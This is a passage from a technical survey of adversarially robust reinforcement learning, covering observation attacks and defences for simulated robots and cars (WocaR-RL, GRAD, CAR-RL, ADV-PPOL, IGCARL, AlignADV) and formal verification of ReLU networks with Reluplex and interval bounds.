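Finding the exact set of triggerable actions is hard, so WocaR-RL uses bounds on the network's outputs, as Oikarinen and colleagues' greedy test does, and its estimate can be too pessimistic for the same reason. A trained adversary gives an estimate that is too optimistic, so the true worst case should lie between the two estimates. In practice this range is not proven, because another trained network, the worst-attack critic, has to learn WocaR-RL's estimate from recorded experience.

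WocaR-RL uses the estimate to favour actions that remain good under later attacks. Suppose the right action at the second junction gives a reward of 7 instead of 5. B is then worth 11 without an attack, so a policy trained in the ordinary way chooses it over A. If training instead scores each action by its ordinary value plus κ times its worst-case value, A scores 10 + 10κ and B scores 11 − 96κ, so the policy learns to choose A for any κ above about 0.01.

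Like SA-PPO, the method also penalises changes in action, but it weights the penalty in each state by the gap between that state's best and worst Q-values. With the original payoffs, the gap is 10 at the first junction and 105 at the second, so the penalty has about ten times more weight at the second, where a mistake is catastrophic.

Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL earned 20 percent more worst-case reward than PA-ATLA on Walker2d, with about half the training samples and half the running time. The simulated walker learned to lower its body instead of hopping. On the Atari game BankHeist, under a PA-AD attack of 3/255, WocaR-RL scored 754, compared with 508 for RADIAL and 489 for SA-DQN. It took 18 hours to train, about as long as RADIAL.

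WocaR-RL did less well in a later comparison. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained several methods and found that the robot version of WocaR-RL clearly beat SA-PPO in the worst case only on HalfCheetah, and did worse than SA-PPO on Ant.

### A new opponent after retraining

An attacker without access to a robot's sensors may still be able to move around in front of them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied this in two-player games between simulated robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents and played well. The researchers froze the victims because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a network and then freeze it. With the victim fixed, the attacker again faces an ordinary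 decision problem. The researchers trained an adversarial opponent against each victim for 20 million steps.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, typical reading for the blocker's position, so it could not see what the blocker was doing. This blinded runner won 99 percent of games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. The adversary had evidently been winning by affecting what the runner observed, even though every observation was accurate.

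The researchers then retrained the runner against the adversary, which cut that adversary's win rate to about 10 percent. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had originally. The retrained runner had also forgotten how to play against a normal blocker. Mixing normal and adversarial blockers in training reduced the forgetting, and a normal blocker then won 57 percent of the time. A new adversary still beat this runner.

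The new adversaries had to switch to tripping the runner, which requires physical contact, so retraining may have removed the original confusion. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated retraining could protect against a range of opponents, and suggest continually adding new ones to a pool.

### Training against a population of adversaries

Training against only the newest adversary can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always answers the opponent's latest move will switch from paper to rock to scissors and never become harder to beat. A player who prepares for all three moves at once ends up mixing them equally, which no opponent can exploit. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

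GRAD, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, applies this idea to robust training:

1. Keep a set of policies and a set of adversaries, and record the average reward for every pairing.
2. Compute the equilibrium mix of policies and of adversaries for that table.
3. Train a new policy against adversaries drawn from their mix.
4. Train a new adversary against policies drawn from theirs.
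5. Add both to the sets and repeat.

The procedure provably converges to an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a limited length and a fixed number of discrete actions. The robots in the experiments have continuous motor commands, so the proof does not cover them. Even where the proof applies, convergence can take an enormous number of rounds in the worst case, and each new policy or adversary is a trained network that may fall short of the best response.

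GRAD also limits how much the perturbation may change between consecutive steps, typically to a fifth of the main budget. The usual budget alone lets an attacker reverse a strong push from one step to the next, which wind rarely does. With the added limit, going from the full budget in one direction to the full budget in the other takes ten steps.

The second limit can make a trained adversary stronger, even though it only removes possible attacks and so cannot strengthen an optimal one. With fewer options to search, training more easily finds attacks that push steadily in one direction, which are hard to withstand. Robots trained with WocaR-RL tended to fall to one side under such attacks. Liang and colleagues report that GRAD was more robust than earlier methods on five simulated robots, both with and without the second limit. To check their own policies, they trained new adversaries from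 scratch against each finished one, the test that Gleave and colleagues' runners had failed.

### Minimising the largest error instead of the average

Li and colleagues instead ask when the best policy without an attack is also the best one under attack. Their answer is that this happens when every allowed false observation has the same best action as the true state. A policy that always picks the best action for what it observes will then still act correctly under attack, so robustness requires no loss of performance when there is no attack.

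The three-state example, in which Zhang and colleagues showed that no optimal policy exists, violates this condition because the attacker can report a state that calls for a different action. Li and colleagues prove that exceptions occur only within the perturbation budget of states where two actions tie for best or where the optimal values jump and the best action changes. They argue that such states are rare enough in complex tasks to ignore.

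That argument is weaker than it sounds when safety is at stake. A car heading straight for an obstacle can pass on the left or the right, and the better side changes with a tiny shift in position. An attacker who keeps shifting the car's position reading from one side to the other could make it swerve back and forth until it hits the obstacle. Such states may be a small share of all possible states, but an attacker has a strong incentive to force the car into them.

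Ordinary training aims for the same best policy but gives much more fragile results, which Li and colleagues attribute to the way it measures error. Training a Q-network reduces the Bellman error, the gap between its estimate Q(s,a) and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Ordinary training makes the average gap small, but the average can be small even when the network makes mistakes in tiny regions throughout the state space.

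Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.01. A network chooses the wrong action in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00002 wide. It is right in 99.9 percent of states, but every state is within 0.01 of one of these intervals, so the attacker can always trigger a mistake. If the largest error in any Q-value is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best, the network chooses the best action in every state. Li and colleagues prove that some decision processes allow this kind of failure when error is measured by any kind of average. The proof does not establish that trained networks actually fail this way.

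Their method, CAR-RL, aims to reduce the largest error, the Bellman infinity-error. Nobody can compute that maximum over all states, so the Q-network version approximates it on each batch of recorded steps:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i e_i,\qquad e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Big|,\qquad \alpha_i\propto e^{e_i/\lambda}.$$

Here $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The method searches for the observation with the largest error at each step, then gives more weight to the steps with larger errors. With λ = 1, two steps with errors of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. With a very small λ, only the worst step counts, and with a very large λ, the result is the plain average.

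On RoadRunner, a network trained on the ordinary average error scored zero under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of 1/255, while CAR-RL scored 48,230. Most of that gain seems to come from the search over observations rather than the emphasis on the largest error, since the search with a plain average over the batch scored 36,760. Counting only the worst step reduced the score to 24,540.

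For robots, a PPO-based version of CAR-RL gave much better worst-case results than the older methods in the comparison. The table shows rewards without an attack and under the worst of six attacks, including both learned adversaries.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | WocaR-RL | CAR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 3518 / 1286 | 3629 / 1171 | 3711 / 1652 |
| Walker2d | 4622 / 336 | 4875 / 997 | 4226 / 1064 | 4755 / 4303 |
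| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 5367 / 2355 | 4069 / 1830 | 5029 / 3099 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 4780 / 1443 | 4723 / 2270 | 5053 / 4860 |

CAR-RL kept over 90 percent of its reward on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but the Walker2d result depends heavily on λ. The worst-case reward was 4303 with λ = 100, but only 1098 with λ = 10 and 1362 with λ = 1000, the last of which is not far from WocaR-RL's. The comparison also leaves out ATLA, PA-ATLA and GRAD, so it doesn't show whether CAR-RL is better than training against a learned adversary.

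## Training against attacks on the safety constraint

The adversaries in the previous experiments all try to lower reward, which makes them poor tests of safety, because a robot that makes little progress may also stay out of danger. Liu and colleagues had an attacker minimise reward on Ant-Run, a task in which the four-legged Ant robot runs along a corridor. Reward fell by 180 to 498, and the average cost of safety violations also fell, from 1.23 to 0.03.

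### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit κ. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit earns more than the best one. If the limit is so loose that the highest-earning policy overall satisfies it, no tempting policies exist and ordinary reinforcement learning is enough.

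The best policy also has a cost of exactly κ, the limit. Suppose κ is 5, a proposed policy has a reward of 500 and a cost of 2, and a tempting policy has a reward of 600 and a cost of 32. A controller could choose between them at random at the start of each episode, using the tempting policy 10 percent of the time. Its expected cost would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5, which is within the limit, and its expected reward would be 510, so the proposed policy is not the best. The same argument rules out any other policy with a cost below κ. The proof relies on this random choice, but Liu and colleagues note that in most environments some ordinary policy also has a cost of exactly κ.

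A perfectly optimised policy therefore has no safety margin, and any attack that raises its expected cost breaks the limit. Trained policies have some margin. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 5, and their undefended policies had average costs between 0 and 4.6 without an attack. Their attacks raised the cost to between 20 and 184, so a thin margin explains why violations are easy to cause but doesn't explain their size.

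### Why raising reward can break a safety limit

Liu and colleagues propose two attackers. The maximum-cost attacker chooses false observations that maximize the policy's expected cost. The maximum-reward attacker chooses ones that maximize its expected reward and ignores cost.

The second attacker works because a policy that receives false observations behaves like some other policy that receives true ones. If an attack raises the reward of the best permitted policy at all, the resulting behaviour is tempting, meaning that it earns more than any permitted policy can, and it must therefore break the limit. The attacker needs no information about the safety rule.

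This proof applies only to the best permitted policy. A more cautious policy can earn extra reward without breaking the limit. For example, the reward of one of Liu and colleagues' defended cars rose from 506 to 553 under the maximum-cost attack, with an average cost of 0.0. That was less than the 561 that the undefended car earned without an attack.

Monitoring reward does not reliably reveal attacks on safety. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulation in which an attack raised the average cost for speeding from 0.01 to 11.9 per episode, while reward fell only from 257 to 247.

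For any fixed policy, an exact maximum-cost attacker and an exact maximum-reward attacker both exist, for the same reason that an optimal reward-reducing adversary does. Computing them for a robot is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues train two critics, $Q_c$ for cost and $Q_r$ for reward, and attack one step at a time:

$$\nu_{MC}(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],\qquad \nu_{MR}(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big].$$

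1. Start from the true observation s.
2. Find the action the policy would take, and look up its estimated cost (or reward) in the true state.
3. Follow the gradient back through the critic and the policy to see which change in the observation would raise that estimate.
4. Move the observation in that direction and cut it back to the budget.
5. Repeat up to 200 times, stopping early if nothing changes.

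The whole search takes less than 10 milliseconds, but the critics don't account for later attacks and may be inaccurate. On the undefended Ant-Run robot, the maximum-cost attack produced a cost of 66, while the maximum-reward attack produced 121. An exact maximum-cost attack would raise cost at least as much as any other attack, so the practical version fell at least 45% short of the highest achievable cost.

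### The training loop

Their defence, ADV-PPOL, trains the policy on attacked observations while it learns to respect the limit. It builds on PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that turns the limit into a price on cost:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;V_r(\pi\circ\nu)-\lambda\big[V_c(\pi\circ\nu)-\kappa\big].$$

Here π∘ν is the policy acting on observations that the attacker ν has falsified, and λ is the penalty weight. With a limit of 5, a cost of 8 and λ = 2, the policy loses 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 points. Training raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

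Each round of training has five steps:

1. Let the policy act on attacked observations, and record the states, rewards and costs.
2. Update the policy to increase reward minus the priced cost.
3. Update the price λ.
4. Update the two critics from the recorded experience, so that the attacker can target the new policy.
5. Increase the attack budget slightly, until it reaches its full size.

Step 5 is there because a strong attack at the start can stop the policy from exploring.

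ADV-PPOL does not use SA-PPO's penalty for changes in action. Unlike ATLA, it does not need a separately trained attack network, because its attacker uses only the critics and the policy's gradient. Training on four processors took from 4 hours for the simplest task to 7 days for the hardest.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the limit under the exact maximum-cost attacker, no attack within the budget can push it over. The proof doesn't cover the attacker they train against, which only approximates the exact one.

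### A bound larger than the largest possible cost

A second set of theorems limits the damage without reference to any particular attacker. They use three quantities:

- L, which measures how sharply the policy reacts. A change of size ε in the observation shifts its action probabilities by at most Lε.
- p, the highest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step, over all states and actions.
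- C, the largest cost of a single step.

An attack on one observation raises the expected discounted cost by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\left(pC+\frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

and for attacks throughout an episode the bound is

$$V_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le\kappa+2L\varepsilon C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99, C = 1 and p = 0.1, the one-step bound is 9.9 and the episodic bound is κ plus 0.1 × 2,080 × 99.1, or about 20,600. A policy that violates the constraint at every step forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the episodic bound is about 200 times the highest possible cost.

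With the other values unchanged, the bound drops below 100 only if Lε is less than about 0.0025, which means that no attack can shift the action probabilities by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it equals κ when ε or L is zero. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the bound is tight for budgets that an attacker might actually have.

They also infer from p that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but following it barely improves the bound. Reducing p from 0.1 to zero changes the last factor from 99.1 to 99, so the case for the defence rests on experiments.

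### Results on six robot tasks

The experiments use three simulated robots: a car, a drone and Ant. In the Run tasks, each step adds 1 to the cost if the robot is outside the corridor and 1 if it is above its speed limit. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle, but each step outside a safe region narrower than the circle adds 1 to the cost. The attack budget is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots in both training and testing.

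Liu and colleagues trained every method five times per task and tested each policy for 50 episodes per attack. The table gives the average cost per episode, first under the maximum-cost attack and then under the maximum-reward attack. The last two columns give the results for ADV-PPOL trained against one attack or the other.

| Task | Undefended | Noise training | SA-PPO penalty | Trained on maximum cost | Trained on maximum reward |
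|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184 / 184 | 184 / 184 | 14 / 12 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 79 / 79 | 0.0 / 33 | 52 / 43 | 3.0 / 13.5 | 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 66 / 121 | 55 / 81 | 71 / 123 | 2.2 / 5.3 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 39 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 126 / 94 | 1.4 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 24 / 20 | 13 / 23 | 73 / 20 | 0.9 / 11.2 | 6.8 / 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 67 / 81 | 36 / 55 | 76 / 82 | 1.9 / 9.0 | 5.7 / 3.0 |

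A Car-Run episode has 200 steps, so a cost of 184 is consistent with a car speeding for nearly the whole episode. Noise training did nothing to prevent this. The SA-PPO penalty cut the cost to 14, and ADV-PPOL cut it to about zero. On the other five tasks, costs ranged from 20 to 126 with the penalty, while ADV-PPOL's highest average was 13.5.

Noise training did help against noise. The undefended policies had nearly perfect safety records when their sensors were exact, but random errors within the same budget, with no attacker, raised their costs to 17 on Car-Run, 21 on Drone-Run and 30 on Car-Circle. Noise training reduced these to 1.0, 1.2 and 2.1. Even ordinary sensor error could therefore have made the undefended policies unsafe.

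Policies trained on the maximum-cost attack had higher costs under the maximum-reward attack on every task except Car-Run, where both costs were close to zero. On Drone-Run, for example, the cost rose from 3.0 to 13.5. All six policies had an average cost below 5 under the attack used in training, but five were above 5 under the other attack. The guarantee for an exact attacker would have ruled out these increases, so the gap measures what the approximate attacker missed. Training on the maximum-reward attack gave more even results, with only three of twelve averages above 5.

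Policies trained with three other constrained algorithms (FOCOPS, SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO) were also safe without an attack and unsafe under one. On Car-Circle, the attacks raised the cost of an undefended FOCOPS policy from zero to between 31 and 49. Training FOCOPS policies against either attack kept the cost below 2.

### The reward lost

ADV-PPOL's safety came with a large loss of reward on some tasks. These are average rewards without an attack, with the loss relative to the undefended policy in brackets:

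| Task | Undefended | Trained on maximum cost | Trained on maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 (10%) | 498 (11%) |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 (12%) | 596 (15%) |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 (24%) | 226 (35%) |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 (35%) | 123 (34%) |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 (40%) | 275 (39%) |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 (56%) | 358 (49%) |

The Circle tasks lose more, perhaps because their reward conflicts more directly with their limit. The car on Car-Run can keep a margin by driving a little slower, but a robot on a Circle task has to stay further from the path that earns the reward.

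Part of the loss in reward may come from how aggressive the undefended policy was. The undefended FOCOPS policy was already cautious, with a reward of only 304 on Car-Circle compared with 447 for PPO-Lagrangian. Training it on the maximum-reward attack did not reduce its reward, which was 306 afterward.

Adding the SA-PPO penalty to the new attacks worked badly. With the maximum-reward attack, the penalised policies earned less than 30 percent of the undefended reward on three of the six tasks, and less than 1 point on two of them. According to Liu and colleagues, the attack searches for observations that trigger high-reward actions, and the penalty then trains the policy to act at those observations as it does in the original, lower-reward state, so the policy learns to avoid the actions it needs for the task.

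### When a defence raises cost

Some of the older defences did worse than no defence. On Car-Circle, the cost under the maximum-cost attack was 39 for the undefended car, 71 after noise training and 126 with the SA-PPO penalty.

The results were similar on Drone-Run under the adaptive maximal action difference (AMAD) attack, which is the MAD attack restricted to the tenth of states with the highest estimated cost. The undefended drone had an average cost of 1.8, the noise-trained one 31 and the penalised one 33. The standard deviations of the last two were 36 and 35, larger than their averages, so some episodes had very high costs and others had little or none.

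The undefended robots may have had low costs only because the attacks left them unable to do their task. The rewards show that this explanation fits only some of the tasks.

It fails on Drone-Run, where the undefended drone kept a reward of 345 out of 346 under the AMAD attack and so was still doing its job. But its low cost doesn't mean it was safe, because its cost was 48 when the plain MAD attack changed observations at every step. Under that attack, the noise-trained drone's cost was 5.6 and the penalised drone's was 57. Noise training therefore looks harmful or very helpful depending on when the same kind of attack is applied.

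On Car-Circle, reduced activity partly explains why the undefended car had a lower cost than the penalised car. The maximum-cost attack cut the undefended car's reward from 447 to 248, which means it was doing much less of its task. The penalised car earned 295, or 19 percent more, but its cost was more than three times as high, and reduced activity can hardly explain all of a difference that large. Across all five attacks that Liu and colleagues ran, the average cost on Car-Circle was 31 undefended, 52 with noise training and 42 with the penalty. ADV-PPOL averaged 2.5 and 0.7.

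The explanation is most convincing on Drone-Circle, where the undefended drone's reward fell from 707 to 153 and its cost was 24, while the penalised drone got a reward of 339 and a cost of 73. A crash that ends the episode can also make the total cost misleadingly low, because a drone on the ground adds no further cost. Fan and colleagues saw this on the same task. As they increased their attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.09 to 0.26, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 percent, and at the larger budgets the total cost per episode fell. A low total is reassuring only if the drone also kept flying and collecting reward. By that standard, ADV-PPOL's result on Drone-Circle is good, because the policy trained on maximum cost received a reward of 394 under the maximum-cost attack and had a cost of 0.9.

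### A later test with a different attack

Fan and colleagues attacked the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The attack learns from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and has no access to the policy's network or critics. The table gives the average cost per episode at a budget of 0.10.

| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
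| Noise training | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| ADV-PPOL, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| ADV-PPOL, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| SA-PPO penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty with maximum-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty with maximum-reward attack | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

This nearly reverses the original ranking. ADV-PPOL gave the car modest protection, but on Drone-Run it did worse than no defence. The penalties, which had done badly in the original tests, now did best. They also reduced reward. On Drone-Run, reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded one penalised policy because it earned almost no reward.

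However, the test attacks allowed changes of up to 0.10, which is twice the budget the car had trained with (0.05) and four times the drone's (0.025). ADV-PPOL's training does not prepare a policy for attacks that large. Fan and colleagues also ran attacks at 0.05, which would have been a fair test for the car, but their comparison of defences gives figures only for 0.10. They tested a single trained policy for each defence and task, and their Drone-Run episodes lasted 300 steps instead of 100. The results are good evidence that ADV-PPOL's protection doesn't extend far beyond its training budget, but weak evidence about its protection within that budget.

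The penalty may also be less robust than its cost of 0.8 suggests. On Car-Circle, Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of 91 for the penalty with the maximum-cost attack, at half of Fan and colleagues' budget of 0.10. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the strongest attack at 0.10 must do at least as much harm to the same policy. The new attack therefore seems to have missed a known weakness, unless the one policy Fan and colleagues tested was much better than the average of Liu and colleagues' five.

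Leaving a margin may be enough in some cases. On Car-Run, FOCOPS policies that drove more slowly, with rewards of 721 to 794 compared with 853, had no cost at budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the undefended PPO-Lagrangian policy.

### Driving adversaries that earn reward only for collisions

A car's reward usually combines safety with other goals, so an adversary that minimises the reward may attack those goals instead of safety. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the driver receives a reward at each step equal to its speed divided by the maximum speed, and loses 1 point for a collision. Slowing the car from full speed to half speed for four steps lowers the total reward by 2 points, while a collision on the last step lowers it by only 1, so an adversary that minimised the total would slow the car rather than make it crash.

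The paper's method, IGCARL, therefore rewards the adversary only for collisions, so the adversary can learn to cause small errors over many steps that lead to a crash. As in Sun and colleagues' PA-AD, a trained network picks a harmful action at each step, here an acceleration, and a gradient attack finds the false observation that triggers it.

The driver trains against this adversary under two constraints, each with its own price:

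- When the observation is true, the adversary's critic must rate the driver's action as unlikely to lead to a collision. This is meant to keep the driver safe when nobody is attacking.
- The driver's actions under true and false observations must stay close together on average.

The test is a left turn across oncoming traffic in a simulator, with 200 episodes per condition. SAC is an ordinary learning algorithm, and SAC-Lagrangian adds a safety constraint to it. DARRL is an earlier defence that trains against one-step attacks meant to cause collisions. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision.

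| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.0 | 0.6 | 64.6 | 93.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 92.3 |
| DARRL | 1.5 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 0.0 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 |

The safety constraint in SAC-Lagrangian gave no protection at the two larger budgets, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' results for undefended policies. IGCARL had the fewest collisions at those budgets. The headline gain of 27.9 percent is relative. The success rate at a budget of 0.05 rose 19 points, from 68.2 to 87.2 percent, and about one turn in eight still ended in a crash.

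At the smallest budget, IGCARL crashed more often than the undefended SAC driver, in 4.0 percent of turns compared with 0.6. The standard deviation of IGCARL's figure is also 4.0 points, so the difference may be due to chance. But small errors are presumably the most common on real roads, and the experiment provides no evidence that the defence helps with them.

IGCARL also did better at an attack budget of 0.05 than at 0.03. If the same driver was tested at both budgets, the adversary must have failed to find the best attack at the larger one. The test attacks came from the same kind of adversary that IGCARL had trained against, which gives IGCARL an advantage over the other methods.

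The collision rate alone would overstate how well another policy in the test drove. This policy, trained with TD3, crashed in 45 percent of turns at 0.03, fewer than SAC, but completed only 3 percent. In the remaining half, it neither crashed nor reached its lane.

### Scenarios too hard to learn from

An adversary can also attack by steering other vehicles into the learner's path. The learner's observations are then accurate, and the danger is real within the simulation. Rewarding the adversary for collisions is a problem because the easiest way to guarantee a collision is to make it unavoidable, for instance by hitting the learner's car from behind out of a blind spot.

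Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, explain why unavoidable crashes are poor training material. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the results of different actions. If braking, swerving and accelerating all end in the same crash and the same penalty, the comparison doesn't show which action was better. They argue that a policy trained on many such scenarios becomes overly cautious, or that its training collapses. Making the other vehicle behave realistically doesn't solve the problem, because a plausible manoeuvre can still make a crash unavoidable.

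The same risk may apply to attacks on observations. A car on Car-Run that stands still satisfies the safety constraint whatever its sensors report. If the attack budget is too large for safe driving, stopping is the best way to satisfy the constraint, and training will push the policy towards it. Liu and colleagues increase the budget gradually, which makes the early stages of training easier but can't make safe driving possible if the final budget is too large.

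Mei and colleagues call a scenario solvable if at least one driving policy could get through it safely. Nobody can check every policy, so their method, AlignADV, uses a rule-based expert driver as a stand-in:

1. Generate many possible paths for the attacking vehicle in a recorded traffic scene.
2. Let the expert drive through the results.
3. Adjust the generator to prefer dangerous paths that the expert survives over paths that it doesn't.

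This reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from more than 600 to about 20, with little change in how varied the attacks were. The expert's failure doesn't prove that a scenario is unsolvable, so the filter probably removes some hard cases that a better driver could have learned from.

AlignADV then uses a second network to predict the current policy's chance of success, p, in each scenario, and samples scenarios for training in proportion to 1 − p. A scenario with a predicted success rate of 20 percent comes up eight times as often as one with a rate of 90 percent. This rule would be harmful without the filter, because impossible scenarios have a success rate of zero and would receive the highest weight.

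The experiments use 480 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, with 98 held back for testing. Mei and colleagues report that their method needed up to 40.6 percent fewer training steps than the baseline methods, and that it had fewer collisions and completed more routes in both normal and adversarial traffic. The gain in normal traffic matters most here because over-cautious driving would show up there as unfinished routes.

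## Guarantees for a single network decision

An attack that fails to change a network's answer proves nothing about input changes that were not tested. A classifier's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the answer is correct as long as the margin is positive. Suppose the best attack found within the budget lowers the margin from 5 to 1. The lowest margin within the budget is then 1 or less, and it may be below zero. A proof needs a lower bound on the margin that holds for every change within the budget. If that bound is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed.

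Researchers obtain such a number by using a solver to check every case, by passing ranges of values through the network, or by taking a vote among the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input.

### Searching every case

Exact verification usually deals with networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a solver has fixed each neuron as on (positive) or off (zero), the network becomes a linear formula, and finding its lowest margin is routine.

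An invented network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows the method:

$$A=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad B=\max(0,\,x_1-2x_2),\qquad \text{margin}=A-B.$$

At the input (0.5, 0.2), the margin is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With a budget of ε = 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Neuron A is always on, because $x_1-x_2$ is at least 0.1. Neuron B can be on or off:

- If B is on, the margin equals $x_2$, which is at least 0.1.
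- If B is off, the margin equals $x_1-x_2$, which is also at least 0.1.

The margin is therefore positive for every allowed change, which completes the proof. The proof needed two cases because one neuron was undecided. Each additional undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided neurons give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoid most of this splitting. Their solver looks for a counterexample, an input in the allowed region that breaks the required property:

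1. Represent each neuron by two variables, its total and its output.
2. Use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to look for values that fit the weights and break the property. At this stage, an output need not match its total.
3. Find a neuron whose output is not the larger of zero and its total, correct it and continue the search.
4. If corrections do not settle a neuron, split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.
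5. Stop with a counterexample, or with a proof that none exists.

In Katz and colleagues' experiments, the solver could ignore many of the neurons. But they also prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that helps explain why. It turns logic puzzles with true-or-false variables into small ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

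Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or an instruction to turn. The researchers proved, for example, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. This proof covers a whole region of possible encounters, whereas most image certificates cover only inputs close to one image. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

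### Adversarial training measured against the true minimum

An exact solver can also find the smallest change that fools a network, and so test a defence without relying on any attack. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. They used a network for MNIST digits with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 97 percent, and trained a second copy adversarially. For 10 digits and each of the 9 wrong labels, they:

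1. ran a strong gradient attack, which gave an upper limit on the smallest change needed;
2. asked Reluplex whether a smaller change would also work;
3. raised the lower limit or reduced the upper limit according to the answer;
4. repeated this until the two limits were within 0.001 of each other.

In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, the average smallest ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This result does not depend on an attack, so no future attack can overturn it. But in 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training made the network easier to fool, by an average of 12.8 percent. The average improvement therefore gives no guarantee for a particular input.

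The factor of 4.2 may also be somewhat high. The solver finished 81 of the 90 cases for the adversarially trained network but only 38 for the ordinary one, so the 35 shared cases are not a random sample. Over all 90 cases, using the best upper limit wherever the solver ran out of time, the average rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3.

The gradient attack's changes were about 12 percent larger than the true minimum on average, which supports using such attacks for training. But in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the change the attack found. If the attack needs a change of 0.10 and the true minimum is 0.06, a test that uses the attack with changes limited to 0.08 will pass a network that an attacker can fool within that limit. Carlini and colleagues found that in the worst cases the gradient had first led the attack away from the nearest error, and that random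 restarts did not help much.

### Passing ranges through the layers

Interval bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It replaces each input with the range of values it could take and calculates a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. Neuron B in the example has weights (1, −2), so its total is lowest when $x_1$ is smallest and $x_2$ is largest, and highest in the opposite case:

$$0.4-2(0.3)=-0.2,\qquad 0.6-2(0.1)=0.4.$$

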